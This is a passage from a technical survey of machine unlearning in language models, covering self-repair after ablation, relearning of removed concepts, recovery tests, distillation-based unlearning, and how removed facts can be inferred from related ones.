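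One source of repair involves no other component changing its output. Before a model turns the residual stream into scores, it rescales the stream to a standard size, in a step called LayerNorm. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, because the head's output pointed in roughly the same direction as the rest. The model then divides by a smaller number, which amplifies everything that remains. If $S$ is the divisor before the ablation and $S'$ the divisor after it, the change in the answer's score is

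$$\Delta\text{score} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the direct effect of removing the head. Suppose the score is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and the divisor shrinks so that $S/S' = 1.02$. The first term is 0.30 and the second −0.51, so the score falls by only 0.21. A 2% change in scale has hidden more than half of the loss.

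After a head was ablated, LayerNorm made up for about 30% of the head's direct effect on average across many layers. Rushing and Nanda call this figure a rough indication because they had to cap extreme values to calculate it. The size of the effect depends on the kind of ablation. Zero ablation shrinks the residual stream most reliably. For one head in a small Pythia model, it could raise the right answer's score even when the head had been supporting that answer.

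Another source of self-repair is erasure by individual neurons. Suppose an early head adds 2.0 to an answer's score, and a later neuron responds by subtracting 1.4, leaving a net contribution of 0.6. If someone removes the head, the neuron stops subtracting, so the score falls by 0.6 instead of 2.0. The difference of 1.4 counts as self-repair, although the neuron has only stopped cancelling part of the head's output. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure.

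A few neurons account for much of this compensation. In Llama-7B, a single neuron in the last MLP made up for at least 10% of one attention head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases where that head mattered most. But the important neurons changed with the text. For one head in a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten most compensating on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Many other neurons also shifted slightly, in directions that largely cancelled out.

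Erasure neurons complicate the removal of a concept. In the example above, deleting only that neuron would raise the answer's score from 0.6 to 2.0. A researcher who deletes every neuron whose vocabulary relates to Harry Potter could therefore delete some that were lowering the scores of Harry Potter answers.

Rushing and Nanda also tentatively suggest that backup heads exist because many layers each improve the model's running prediction, so that several heads can do the same job and the first to do it leaves a signal that it is done. If someone removes that head, the signal is missing and a later head does the job. In support of this, when Rushing and Nanda gave GPT-2's backup heads the input that the main name-copying heads normally receive, the backups copied names too. However, heads for some more basic tasks, such as looking at the previous token, didn't seem to have backups.

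### Repair as standing opposition

All these studies compared a normal model with one from which something had been deleted. In the opening example, that gives two measurements of head B, 0.5 before the deletion and 1.7 after. B could be a backup that switches on when A's signal disappears, or it could always oppose A in proportion to A's signal and stop when the signal disappears. Both explanations fit these two measurements, but a third measurement, with A's signal reduced by half, could distinguish them. A switch might leave B at 0.5 or move it to 1.7, while proportional opposition would put it at 1.1.

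Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, made this kind of measurement in four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked each model whether statements were true or false, using pairs that differed in a single attribute. In each model, they found one or two neurons, which they call the core, that carried more than half of the verdict. Carrying the verdict that a statement is true is different from storing the facts that the verdict depends on. They then changed the strength of the core's signal in steps and measured how much each of 81 later units contributed to the correct verdict.

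They call the strength of the signal the dose, $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ the core has its normal value, and at $\lambda = -1$ it has the value from the partner statement. At $\lambda = 0$ it is halfway between the two and carries no information about which statement the model has read. They propose that the contribution of unit $r$ follows a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

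Here $\text{own}_r$ is what the unit contributes when the core carries no signal, and $\gamma_r$ is how strongly it responds to the core. If B followed this law, its line would be $1.7 - 1.2\lambda$. B would add 1.7 regardless of A and subtract $1.2\lambda$ in response to A. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay.

Of the 81 units, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. The researchers fitted the lines to three doses and used them to predict the units' contributions at two doses in between. The typical error was 9% of a unit's full range of response. This is good evidence against a sudden switch, though other smooth curves would probably have fitted too.

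Their account may also explain why earlier results were so noisy. Suppose a core neuron has the value 6 on a true statement and 4 on its false partner. Setting it to 5 would remove its signal. Zero ablation sets it to 0, which is a dose of −5 for the true statement, far beyond the value for a false one. For the false statement, it is a dose of +5, which exaggerates the normal signal instead of removing it. Mean ablation is better on average, but it can still be a large dose when the two values in a pair are close together. Experimenters who use these methods therefore give different prompts different doses without choosing them.

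Some earlier findings fit this account well. In the small Pythia model, the most compensating neurons usually opposed the answer before the ablation and opposed it less afterwards, as counterweights would. The MLPs in Chinchilla behaved the same way. Ahmad and colleagues also returned to the name-copying task in GPT-2 Small and found that seven of the ten heads they could test followed the law, all as counterweights.

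Other findings fit less well. The neurons that compensated in Pythia differed from text to text, whereas Ahmad and colleagues fitted one slope per unit on one task. Their slopes may be stable only because they used the same question in every prompt. They also chose units with vocabulary related to truth or falsity, so the ratio of counterweights to relays among them is little evidence about the rest of the network.

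The two groups also give different estimates of LayerNorm's contribution. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined to it, while Rushing and Nanda put its effect at about 30%. The lower figure doesn't refute the higher one, because the two are shares of different quantities and come from different experiments. Deleting a whole head often shrinks the residual stream, but replacing a neuron's value with one from a similar statement may not.

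A straight line also doesn't show whether the model has a second route to the answer. Suppose the second component in the toy model is $f = u - x$, which opposes $x$ in exact proportion, with no switch. If $x is deleted, the output is still $u$, because $f$ receives $u$ independently. So Ahmad and colleagues can be right that nothing new switches on even if the network has a backup copy of the information. For someone trying to remove a concept, $\text{own}_r$ matters more than the slope. A unit that adds nothing once the core is silent only opposed the core, while a unit that still adds 1.7 has some other source for the answer.

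The researchers found signs of such redundancy in the models with two core neurons. Changing either core neuron alone affected some of the later units, and changing both affected more of them. At low doses, changing both had a larger effect than the two separate changes added together. They attribute the difference to the unchanged core neuron, which kept supplying part of the signal when they changed only one.

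### Relearning in similar neurons

A network can compensate much more effectively with further training, because it can build new representations. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) investigated where a deleted concept returns. They trained three small models, DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2, to label names of people, places and organizations in text. They then ranked each model's neurons by how differently they responded to place names and to other words, set the weights of the top half to zero, and retrained the model on the same task.

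The table gives the models' F1 scores for labelling all kinds of names, where 1 is perfect. An epoch is one pass through the training data. For comparison, the researchers also deleted the same number of neurons at random from DistilGPT2.

| Model and neurons deleted | Before | After deletion | 2 epochs | 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, place names | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
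| DistilGPT2, place names | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, random | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT recovered almost completely after two epochs of retraining, and the concept moved to an earlier part of the network. Before the deletion, the last layer had the largest share of neurons that responded strongly to place names, at 22%. After retraining, that share had fallen to 9%, and layer 4 had the largest share, at 20%.

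Lo and colleagues suggest that a concept returns to neurons that already had a similar meaning. One surviving neuron in layer 5 of DistilBERT originally responded most to "1970", "Bronze", "Administrative", "Thoroughbred" and "Egyptian". After two epochs of retraining, its top words were "Palestinian", "Maltese", "Egyptian", "Venezuelan" and "Damascus". After eight epochs, they included "Bronze" again, along with "Maltese" and "Malaysian". The neuron had become more sensitive to words about places but still responded to some of its original words.

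To check this more widely, the researchers compared the average word vector of each neuron's top words before the deletion and after retraining. In DistilBERT, neurons that responded strongly to place names after retraining tended to have kept similar meanings. In DistilGPT2, most neurons had kept similar meanings whether or not they had picked up the concept. Lo and colleagues caution against drawing a definite link between a neuron's earlier meaning and its picking up the concept. A link is plausible because a neuron already sensitive to "Egyptian" might need only a small change to respond to "Damascus", but the experiment doesn't show that this is why the concept returned where it did.

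The deletion was also too broad to isolate one concept. It removed half of the neurons, and DistilBERT's F1 score fell by 95% for places and 96% for names of all kinds. In DistilGPT2, random deletion did far more harm than deleting the supposed place-name neurons, so those neurons may not have been especially important. Because the retraining used labelled examples of place names, the models may have learned the concept again, with help from whatever remained, instead of recovering something that had survived the deletion.

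### Recovered or newly taught

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) introduces a test that separates these possibilities. Deeb and Roger apply an unlearning method to a set of independent facts, chosen so that knowing some of them doesn't help anyone guess the rest. Then they retrain the model on some of the facts and ask about the others. If the model answers the held-out questions correctly, the retraining can't have taught it those answers, so the information must still have been in the weights.

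The PISCES study also retrained its models on text that left out the answers to the test questions. But facts about a single concept such as Harry Potter often imply each other, so a model might work out a missing fact from the retraining text. Independent facts, such as the exact years of unrelated historical events, mostly avoid this problem because knowing one gives almost no help with another.

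Deeb and Roger define removal in terms of information. Suppose the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948. If an unlearning method $U$ has completely removed this fact, the edited weights shouldn't depend on which year was correct. In symbols, if $\theta$ is the original weights and $Y$ the correct answer, the mutual information between the edited weights and the answer is zero:

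$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

Nobody can calculate this directly for a language model, so the researchers use accuracy on the held-out facts as an estimate. They tested Llama 3 8B with three sets of facts that it had learned in its original training, namely the years of twentieth-century events, general exam questions, and questions about hazardous subjects. Each time, they retrained on 628 facts and tested on 157 others. For comparison, they also retrained the original model in the same way:

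$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after retraining}}$$

The tested methods were RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient difference, which trains the model to predict the unwanted text badly and other text well. With damage to other knowledge limited to 5%, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method. RMU failed to remove knowledge of the years in which events happened, even at strengths that badly damaged the model's other abilities.

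The recovery rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge came back, because it includes lucky guesses. With four possible answers, a model that knew nothing would still get 25%. If the original model scored 60%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 52.8%. Subtracting 25 points from both scores to account for guessing would lower the recovery rate to 79%, so most of the knowledge would still have come back.

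The results were different for facts the researchers had taught the model themselves. They invented names and years of birth, fine-tuned the model on them, and applied the same unlearning methods. RMU again left most of the knowledge recoverable, but the recovery rate was below 35% with the other two methods. A model that had never seen these facts scored at most 31.2% after the same retraining, which suggests that little of the knowledge survived. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse. If so, tests that teach a model invented facts and then remove them, which are common in unlearning research, will make a method look more thorough than it is. But this was a single set of invented facts, and it differed from the other sets by being random as well as recently learned.

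A high recovery rate is much stronger evidence that knowledge remains than a low rate is that it was removed. To check that their test could detect hidden knowledge, Deeb and Roger created a model that certainly had some. They taught it invented birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then trained it to suppress some of the birthdays by changing only the second half. Its accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays brought it back to 83%. But if a method hid every fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not uncover the others, and the test would miss knowledge that was still there.

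The results suggest that the methods mostly suppress many facts through one shared mechanism, so reversing the suppression for some facts also reverses it for the rest. Retraining had a similar effect on Hinton and colleagues' damaged network, but that damage was random noise, whereas Llama had learned a tendency to answer wrongly.

### Copying an unlearned model into a new one

If the knowledge survives in the old weights, one remedy is to start with new weights and train them by distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a teacher model. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether a student could learn to match the outputs of a teacher that had undergone unlearning without also acquiring the knowledge that remained in the teacher's weights.

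The first experiment tested an ideal case. It used two small models of the same size, one trained on English and Korean text and the other on English alone. The aim was to remove the Korean from the bilingual model. The English-only model was called the oracle because it behaves exactly as a perfectly unlearned model should. Two students were then trained to copy the oracle's outputs on both languages, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights.

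Both students produced almost the same outputs as the oracle. But when the researchers trained all three models on Korean, the student that had started from the bilingual weights learned it much faster than the other two, which learned at about the same speed. The same thing happened when they removed multiplication and division from a model that could also add and subtract. So two models can give nearly identical answers while one has far more of the removed ability left in its weights.

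This comparison needs the oracle because any model will learn Korean if trained on enough of it. Fast relearning shows leftover knowledge only if the model learns Korean faster than one that never knew it. Oracles are easy to train at this scale of 100 million parameters, but training one for a large commercial model would cost as much as the retraining that unlearning is meant to avoid.

Lee and colleagues next replaced the oracle with teachers that had gone through ordinary unlearning. Students that started from random weights again relearned the removed ability much more slowly than their teachers did, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained without it. The quality of the teacher mattered, and in the arithmetic test the RMU teacher's student resisted relearning less well than the others. The RMU teacher had kept 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and still got 6.8% of the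 multiplication and division problems right, while the best teacher had kept 80% accuracy and got 1.3% right.

*DUET* (2026), which also uses distillation for unlearning, found a more serious problem with a bad teacher. The teacher had been trained by gradient ascent to predict the unwanted text badly, and had lost much of its general knowledge. Copying this teacher's outputs removed the unwanted knowledge poorly and passed on the general damage. Copying only its outputs on the unwanted text worked better, but not as well as the study's own method.

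Training a student from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried a partial version. They shrink the unlearned model's weights, add random noise, and then train the damaged model to match the outputs it had before the damage:

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is the noise, $\beta$ sets its size, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old weights to replace, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Larger values of $\alpha$ made relearning slower but required more training to repair the model. For Korean, even $\alpha = 0.2$ helped noticeably, while for arithmetic the improvement was meaningful only from about 0.55. At the strongest settings, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one trained from scratch on filtered data, and producing it took 60–80% as much computation. Only 0.01% of the training data needed to be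 labeled to identify what to remove.

The method gave weaker results on a more realistic task, removing knowledge of hazardous biology and computer security from Gemma 2 2B. It slowed relearning in every test, but the model's score on the general exam MMLU fell by nearly 5% on average, and other methods offered a similar balance between removal and damage. Lee and colleagues think the repair stage was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much text as the original training.

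Korean and multiplication are also easier to separate from the rest of a model's abilities than Harry Potter is. English text contains little Korean, so a teacher can pass on its English without revealing much Korean. A teacher that has unlearned Harry Potter still has to pass on its knowledge of Rowling and boarding-school fantasy, and the student could also learn anything those outputs reveal about the novels.

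## How related facts lead back to removed knowledge

A model may give a removed answer even if no copy of it survives in the weights and no self-repair takes place, because the model can reach it from other facts it still knows. This is called bridging. It can happen by deduction, when retained facts imply the removed one. For example, if a model knows that Arthur Weasley is the father of both Ron and Ginny, it can deduce that Ron and Ginny are siblings. Bridging can also happen by association, when the model links one attribute of a person directly to another, such as a lightning-shaped scar to a talent for Quidditch, without deduction or the person's name. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering can also reconstruct the name. It might read a description of a boy with a scar, write that this must be Harry Potter, and then recall what it associates with that name.

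### Facts that imply each other

Wu, Yadav and colleagues give an example of deduction in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024). Suppose a model should forget that Camila Flores has a child called Wyatt Ross. If it still knows that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross, a user can extract those two facts and deduce the third. The rule is

$$(X, \text{husband}, Z) \wedge (Y, \text{father}, Z) \rightarrow (X, \text{child}, Y)$$

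which reads: if X's husband is Z and Y's father is Z, then X's child is Y. In real families the rule can fail, since Wyatt might be Xavier's son from an earlier marriage, but the researchers treat it as certain.

The deductive closure $\Omega$ of a set of facts contains those facts and everything that follows from them by repeated use of the rules. Let $K$ be the facts the model knew, $U$ the facts that an unlearning method removed, and $R$ the rules. The method has deeply unlearned a fact $k$ if

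$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U,\ R)$$

so that nobody can derive $k$ from what the model retains. If the method removes $k$ but leaves facts that imply it, the unlearning is superficial.

There is usually more than one way to block a deduction. Here the model could forget either who Camila's husband is or who Wyatt's father is. A minimal deep unlearning set is a set of facts whose removal blocks every derivation of the target, and that includes no fact that could have been kept. Wu and colleagues built a test from 100 invented people, with 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts and 48 rules. For more than half of the facts, their search found between 6 and 17 minimal sets. Deeply unlearning a single fact could require removing more than ten others.

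The researchers taught these facts to four models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, then tried to remove 55 family relationships, one at a time. Recall was the share of a minimal set that a method removed, measured on the set it came closest to removing completely. Accuracy was the share of all facts outside that set that the model kept. Removing only the target fact was easy, and gradient ascent did it with little other loss. But none of the four methods reached 0.8 on both measures. The best accuracy at a recall of at least 0.8 was 0.77, from gradient ascent on Llama 2 7B, which means the model lost nearly a quarter of the facts outside the minimal set. Most of the damage was to other family relationships, of which only about 60% survived, compared with over 80% of the biographical facts.

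Even at a recall of 0.8, the deduction still works, because blocking every derivation requires removing all of some minimal set. The test may also be easier than removing real knowledge, because the models had learned the invented families by fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger found that two of their three unlearning methods removed facts learned by fine-tuning much more thoroughly than facts from the original training.

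### Supporting subgraphs

A real model is more confident of some facts than of others, and many useful inferences are only probable. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, try to account for both. They ask the model whether a statement is correct, with the possible answers Yes, No and Unknown, and measure the entropy of its answer:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of answer $i$. Entropy is 0 when one answer has all the probability and about 1.58 when each of the three answers has a third. The researchers first rescale the probabilities so that, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. For Llama 3 8B, rescaling reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 47.5 percentage points to 3.1.

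A fact counts as known if Yes is the model's most likely answer and the entropy is at most 1. The first condition is necessary because entropy is also low when the model assigns nearly all the probability to No.

In one of their examples, the fact to be unlearned is that Oxford Properties, a property company, owns Brookfield Place in Toronto. The table shows the entropy of this fact and of two related ones before and after unlearning.

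| Fact | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Properties owns Brookfield Place | 0.411 | 1.205 |
| Oxford Properties owns Brookfield Office Properties | 0.349 | 0.726 |
| Brookfield Office Properties owns Brookfield Place | 0.132 | 0.361 |

Before unlearning, an entropy of 0.411 corresponds to a Yes probability of 92–94%. Afterwards the target's entropy is 1.205, above the threshold of 1, so it counts as forgotten. But the other two facts still count as known, with Yes probabilities of roughly 80–86% and 93–95%. Together they imply the target, because a company that owns the owner of a building also owns the building, at least indirectly. If the two facts were independent, the model would give the pair a probability of at least 74%. The target's own probability can be at most 69% at its new entropy, so the two facts now support the target more strongly than the model's direct answer does.

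The model is probably wrong about one of these facts, since Brookfield Office Properties belongs to the Brookfield group. But Wei and colleagues require only that the model accept the supporting facts, whether or not they are true.

For each target, the researchers collect the retained facts that form paths of up to three steps from its subject to its object. They call this the supporting subgraph. They choose which facts to test the model on by looking up nearby entities in YAGO3-10, a database of more than a million facts built largely from Wikipedia. They then give the subgraph, with its entropies, to OpenAI's o4-mini and instruct it to treat every fact as true and use no other knowledge. This judge rates how easily one can infer the target, from 0 for no logical connection to 5 for very strong support, and a rating of 3 or more means the inference is reasonable. The unlearning effectiveness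 score is the average relative fall in this rating, so a drop from 5 to 2 counts as 0.6.

Wei and colleagues tested five unlearning methods, each in several versions, on 200 facts from each of two models. When they counted the supporting facts instead of testing only the target, effectiveness was at least 20% lower in most cases and over 30% lower in more than half. Some of the largest percentage drops mean little, because the method scored low even when only the target was tested. For example, one score fell by 94%, but only from 0.181 to 0.010.

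Negative preference optimization (NPO) makes the unwanted text less likely than it was in the original model. One version on Llama scored 0.690 on the targets alone and 0.585 with their supporting facts included, and left 94% of the model's answers about nearby facts unchanged. Only two runs scored above 0.9 with supporting facts included, and they left 18% and 61% of nearby answers unchanged. Those runs probably stopped the model from reaching the target through related facts by damaging its knowledge of nearby facts in general.

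The judge's ratings correlated strongly with those of three PhD students on 50 subgraphs, but both made mistakes. The human score for one subgraph of 47 facts was 0, although the subgraph contained the target. Another target was that Mooresville, North Carolina, is in Iredell County. The human rating of 4 relied on a path that put Mooresville in Mecklenburg County, Mecklenburg County in the town of Pineville, and Pineville in Iredell County. The conclusion is true, but the path includes a false step, because a county can't be inside one of its towns. The judge missed this path and gave a 1.

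Not every supporting path is a deduction. The study counts the fact that the footballer Alexander Morten played for Wanderers F.C. as inferable because the model still accepts that he worked there, which is nearly the same fact. It also counts Bridgewater Township's location in Somerset County as inferable because a neighbouring town is there, but this is only a good guess, since neighbouring towns can be in different counties. A high rating therefore shows that a capable reader could recover or guess the target from what the model accepts, not that the unlearned model makes the inference itself.

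### Entanglement and leakage

If related facts help to bring back a removed one, facts with more connections might leak more often. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, tested this with a framework called SKEB. They drew a graph of 1,296 people, places and things from the Harry Potter books, linking those that occur in the same chapters. A second graph linked 1,550 entities from Wikipedia articles about US senators who served between 2000 and 2010. They then scored each prompt $x$ by the entities it mentions:

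$$\text{entanglement}(x) = \sum_{n \in x} \text{freq}(n) \times 0.85^{\,\text{hops}(n)}$$

Here $\text{freq}(n)$ is how often the prompt mentions entity $n$, and $\text{hops}(n)$ is the number of links from $n$ to the nearest anchor, such as a main character. A prompt that names Harry and a character two links from the nearest anchor, once each, scores $1 + 0.85^2 = 1.72$. Without the second character, it would score 1. The score therefore largely reflects how many prominent names a prompt contains. It is calculated without the model, so it measures connections in the source text, not overlap between representations.

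The researchers gave four models 300 prompts on each subject, with each prompt worded plainly and in three persuasive ways, such as an appeal to authority. They tested the original models and versions trained to unlearn the subject, either with Eldan and Russinovich's method or by gradient ascent with a penalty for changing predictions on other text. The table gives the range of correlations between a prompt's entanglement and how factual the answers were.

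| Model version | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Original | +0.39 to +0.51 |
| Eldan and Russinovich's method | +0.16 to +0.33 |
| Gradient ascent with penalty | −0.25 to −0.14 |

Shah and colleagues attribute the change of sign to how each method affects shared weights. Eldan and Russinovich's method trains the model to give generic continuations, which may cover up the old connections without breaking them. Well-connected facts would then still be the easiest to recall. Gradient ascent directly reduces the probability of many related passages. Each step changes weights that those passages share, so the most connected facts would be damaged most. This fits the distributed picture, in which changing the connections for chimpanzees also changes those for gorillas. But the researchers inferred this explanation from the models' answers without examining the weights.

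They also tried to show that entanglement causes the difference by rewriting prompts to raise or lower their entanglement scores. Raising the scores of low-entanglement prompts increased factual recall from 0.11 to 0.69 after unlearning with Eldan and Russinovich's method, but reduced it from 0.13 to 0.04 after gradient ascent. Lowering the scores of high-entanglement prompts reduced recall from 0.74 to 0.12 after Eldan and Russinovich's method and increased it from 0.37 to 0.62 after gradient ascent.

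These shifts are large, but rewriting the prompts changed more than entanglement. One prompt said that Hermione cast a spell to protect her friends. The new version named the spell, two friends, a location and the battle, so a model could give a more factual answer just by repeating the prompt. The grading wouldn't have accounted for this, because the language models that did it were given each answer without the question and told to estimate how much of the answer was verifiable.

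Other results from the same study conflict with the negative correlation. Before the rewriting, models unlearned by gradient ascent recalled more on the high-entanglement prompts (0.37) than on the low-entanglement ones (0.13). Appeals to authority had the highest average entanglement of the four wordings, and they increased these models' recall in all eight combinations of model and subject. The correlations compare prompts with the same wording, and the change of sign may be real for those comparisons, but the evidence that entanglement causes it is weak.

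Shah and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict, before any unlearning, whether the answer to a prompt would be factual. Their best classifier had an AUC of 0.834 on prompts it hadn't seen, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its inputs were the entanglement scores, the unlearning method (or the lack of one), the model's size, the subject and the wording, so much of its success may come from the information about whether the model had been unlearned. Each entanglement measure alone had an AUC of about 0.51, though an effect with opposite signs for different methods would partly explain this. A classifier trained on one subject and tested on the other had an AUC of only 0.65 to 0.69. Developers might use such predictions to decide which facts to check first, but it's hard to tell from the AUC of 0.834 how much entanglement contributes to them.

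### Answers without the name

The facts in a supporting subgraph mostly name the person or thing in question. *ShadowBench* (Maharjan and Liu, 2026) tests whether a model can connect two facts about an unnamed person or thing. The model reads a description of "the subject" and chooses which of several other facts is about the same subject. For example, it might have to connect the person who proposed the Hyperloop with the founding of Neuralink, when the question doesn't mention Elon Musk. The wrong options are facts about others of the same field, gender and era, so the model can't easily rule them out.

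Models do worse on questions about a person when the questions leave out the person's name. On questions about little-known actors, the drop was 20.6 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 16.7 points for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Maharjan and Liu conclude that names are the main way into a model's knowledge. That may be true, but without the name the model also has to work out who the question is about, which would make the question harder for a person too.

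They then tried to make Qwen3-8B and Llama 3 8B forget Musk, using gradient ascent and two methods that are also designed to preserve other knowledge, gradient difference and NPO. They tested each model on questions it had originally answered correctly with reasoning that named Musk. The table shows how often the models still wrote his name, how often they chose the right answer, and their accuracy on similar questions about related people and companies.

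| Model and method | Wrote the name | Correct about Musk | Correct about neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, gradient ascent | 93.5% | 58.4% | 76.8% |
| Qwen, gradient difference | 89.6% | 68.8% | 73.7% |
| Qwen, NPO | 92.2% | 64.9% | 75.8% |
| Llama, gradient ascent | 0% | 38.9% | 48.4% |
| Llama, gradient difference | 2.5% | 40.0% | 52.0% |
| Llama, NPO | 36.4% | 35.0% | 36.5% |

Qwen kept reconstructing Musk's name after the unlearning that was meant to remove it. Its accuracy on Musk fell from 100%, but so did its accuracy on the neighbours. With gradient difference, Qwen ended up only 5 points worse on Musk than on the neighbours. Llama wrote the name much less often, but it also lost about half or more of its correct answers about the neighbours.

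Maharjan and Liu call this an "illusion of forgetting" because unlearning appeared to succeed when test questions named Musk. The evidence for this is clearest with NPO, which lowered the overlap between Qwen's direct answers and the correct ones from 0.311 to 0.112. Gradient ascent lowered it only to 0.272 and gradient difference to 0.282, so those two methods hardly changed the direct answers either.

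To test whether writing the name helps, the researchers took 50 questions that Qwen had answered correctly and told it not to mention the subject's name in its reasoning. Accuracy fell from 100% to 63%. Writing the name probably helps, but the unusual instruction could have lowered accuracy by itself, and a comparison with another restriction would have shown by how much. The model still answered most of the questions correctly, and it may have represented the name internally without writing it, much as other models represented "Italy" when a prompt mentioned only a country shaped like a boot.

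The researchers repeated the NPO experiment with famous and obscure subjects from technology, tennis and acting. The models wrote the famous names in more than 74% of cases. They never wrote the obscure names but still answered 60–90% of the questions correctly. Maharjan and Liu suggest that the models had direct links between the obscure subjects' attributes. If so, a filter that looks for a forbidden name would miss this leakage.

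But some of these answers could be guesses based on topic. If a question describes someone's early work on computer chips, a later award for chip design is a likely answer, whoever the person is. Carefully chosen wrong options reduce this problem but don't rule it out. Testing a model that had never encountered these people would show how many questions it could answer by guessing.

### Cutting the supporting paths

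If a model can recover a removed fact from related facts, one remedy is to remove some of those too. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a three-stage method called DUMIC that tries to remove as little related knowledge as possible.

In the first stage, DUMIC searches for paths from the target's subject to its object. It prompts the model for facts about the subject, then for facts about each entity in the answer, and so on. It also uses the Jacobian lens to find entities that are present in the model's middle layers but missing from its answers. In the second stage, a language model discards paths that don't support the target, and DUMIC keeps only facts to which the original model assigns enough confidence.

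The third stage chooses which facts to remove. Each fact has a cost equal to the model's confidence in it, and DUMIC finds the cheapest set that breaks every path, known as a minimum cut. Suppose the target is that Ron and Ginny are siblings, and the model has these made-up confidences:

| Supporting fact | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Arthur is Ron's father | 0.95 |
| Arthur is Ginny's father | 0.80 |
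| Molly is Ron's mother | 0.90 |
| Molly is Ginny's mother | 0.85 |

One path goes through Arthur and another through Molly. Removing all four facts would carry a penalty of 3.50, but removing only the two about Ginny breaks both paths with a penalty of 1.65. Even this lowest-penalty option deletes true facts that nobody asked to remove, because the model would no longer know who Ginny's parents are.

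Wang and colleagues tested DUMIC on Harry Potter facts in Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B. For each model, they chose the 100 known facts with the most supporting paths. They compared removing these targets alone, with all the supporting facts they had found, and with the minimum cut. The table gives the results with gradient ascent. A path scores 1 if the model gets any fact on it wrong. Otherwise, its score is the relative fall in the model's confidence in the path's weakest fact. The last two columns show the share of answers about nearby facts that stayed the same and accuracy on a reasoning test, which was 90.0% for Qwen and 81.4% for Gemma before removal.

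| Model and facts removed | Path score | Nearby answers unchanged | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, targets only | 0.799 | 88.5% | 89.4% |
| Qwen, all supporting facts | 0.963 | 70.7% | 87.4% |
| Qwen, minimum cut | 0.926 | 74.5% | 88.6% |
| Gemma, targets only | 0.552 | 88.8% | 74.0% |
| Gemma, all supporting facts | 1.000 | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma, minimum cut | 0.690 | 90.5% | 69.8% |

Gemma's perfect score after the removal of all supporting facts means little, because none of its answers about nearby facts stayed the same and it failed the whole reasoning test. It kept most of its general knowledge, though, with its MMLU score falling from 76.0% to 73.8%. The minimum cut avoided the collapse in nearby answers and reasoning but left many paths at least partly intact. On Qwen it broke most of them, but the share of unchanged nearby answers was 14 percentage points lower than when only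 the targets were removed. The best compromise on Qwen was a version of NPO that also trains on text to be kept. With this method, the cut raised the path score from 0.555 to 0.883, while the share of unchanged nearby answers fell from 94.8% to 89.1%.

These figures understate the damage. The set of nearby facts excludes each target's supporting subgraph, so if training removes the facts about Ginny's parents to remove the fact that she is Ron's sister, that loss doesn't count as damage and even improves the path score. Removing only the targets from Qwen already gave a path score of 0.799, which means that the training had also weakened many supporting facts.

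The cut also protects only against paths the search found. The lens increased the share of targets with at least one verified path from 76% to 93% on Gemma and from 91% to 96% on Qwen. But the method became less effective as the number of targets grew, with the average path score on Qwen falling from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.92 for 100 and 0.73 for 200. Wang and colleagues suggest that the search may have missed more of the paths to the additional targets.

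Results were also weaker with LoRA, a training method that uses fewer computing resources by adjusting only a small set of added weights. On Qwen, two of the five unlearning methods scored below 0.15 with the minimum cut. Gradient ascent reached 0.789, but accuracy on the reasoning test fell to 62.2%.

### When an inference counts as leakage

Suppose a model has completely lost the fact that Ron and Ginny are siblings, but still contains the facts about who their parents are and infers the relationship from them. Whether this is leakage depends on why someone wanted the fact removed.

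If the purpose is to protect a person's privacy or keep dangerous information from users, it matters little whether the model recalls the answer or infers it. Removing someone's home address doesn't protect them if the model still supplies everything needed to work it out. Deep unlearning is the right standard for this purpose, but it may still be too weak. Wei and colleagues' judge could use only facts the model accepts, while a real attacker could combine a fact from the model with one from a public record. But if all the supporting facts are on Wikipedia, removing them makes the model less useful and barely slows an attacker.

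If the purpose is instead to undo training on particular texts, inferring a removed fact from related facts is legitimate, and preventing it is collateral damage. Eldan and Russinovich wanted to imitate a model never trained on the Harry Potter novels. Such a model could still learn about the Weasley parents from film reviews and infer that their children are siblings. An unlearned model that couldn't make this inference would know less than the model it was supposed to imitate.

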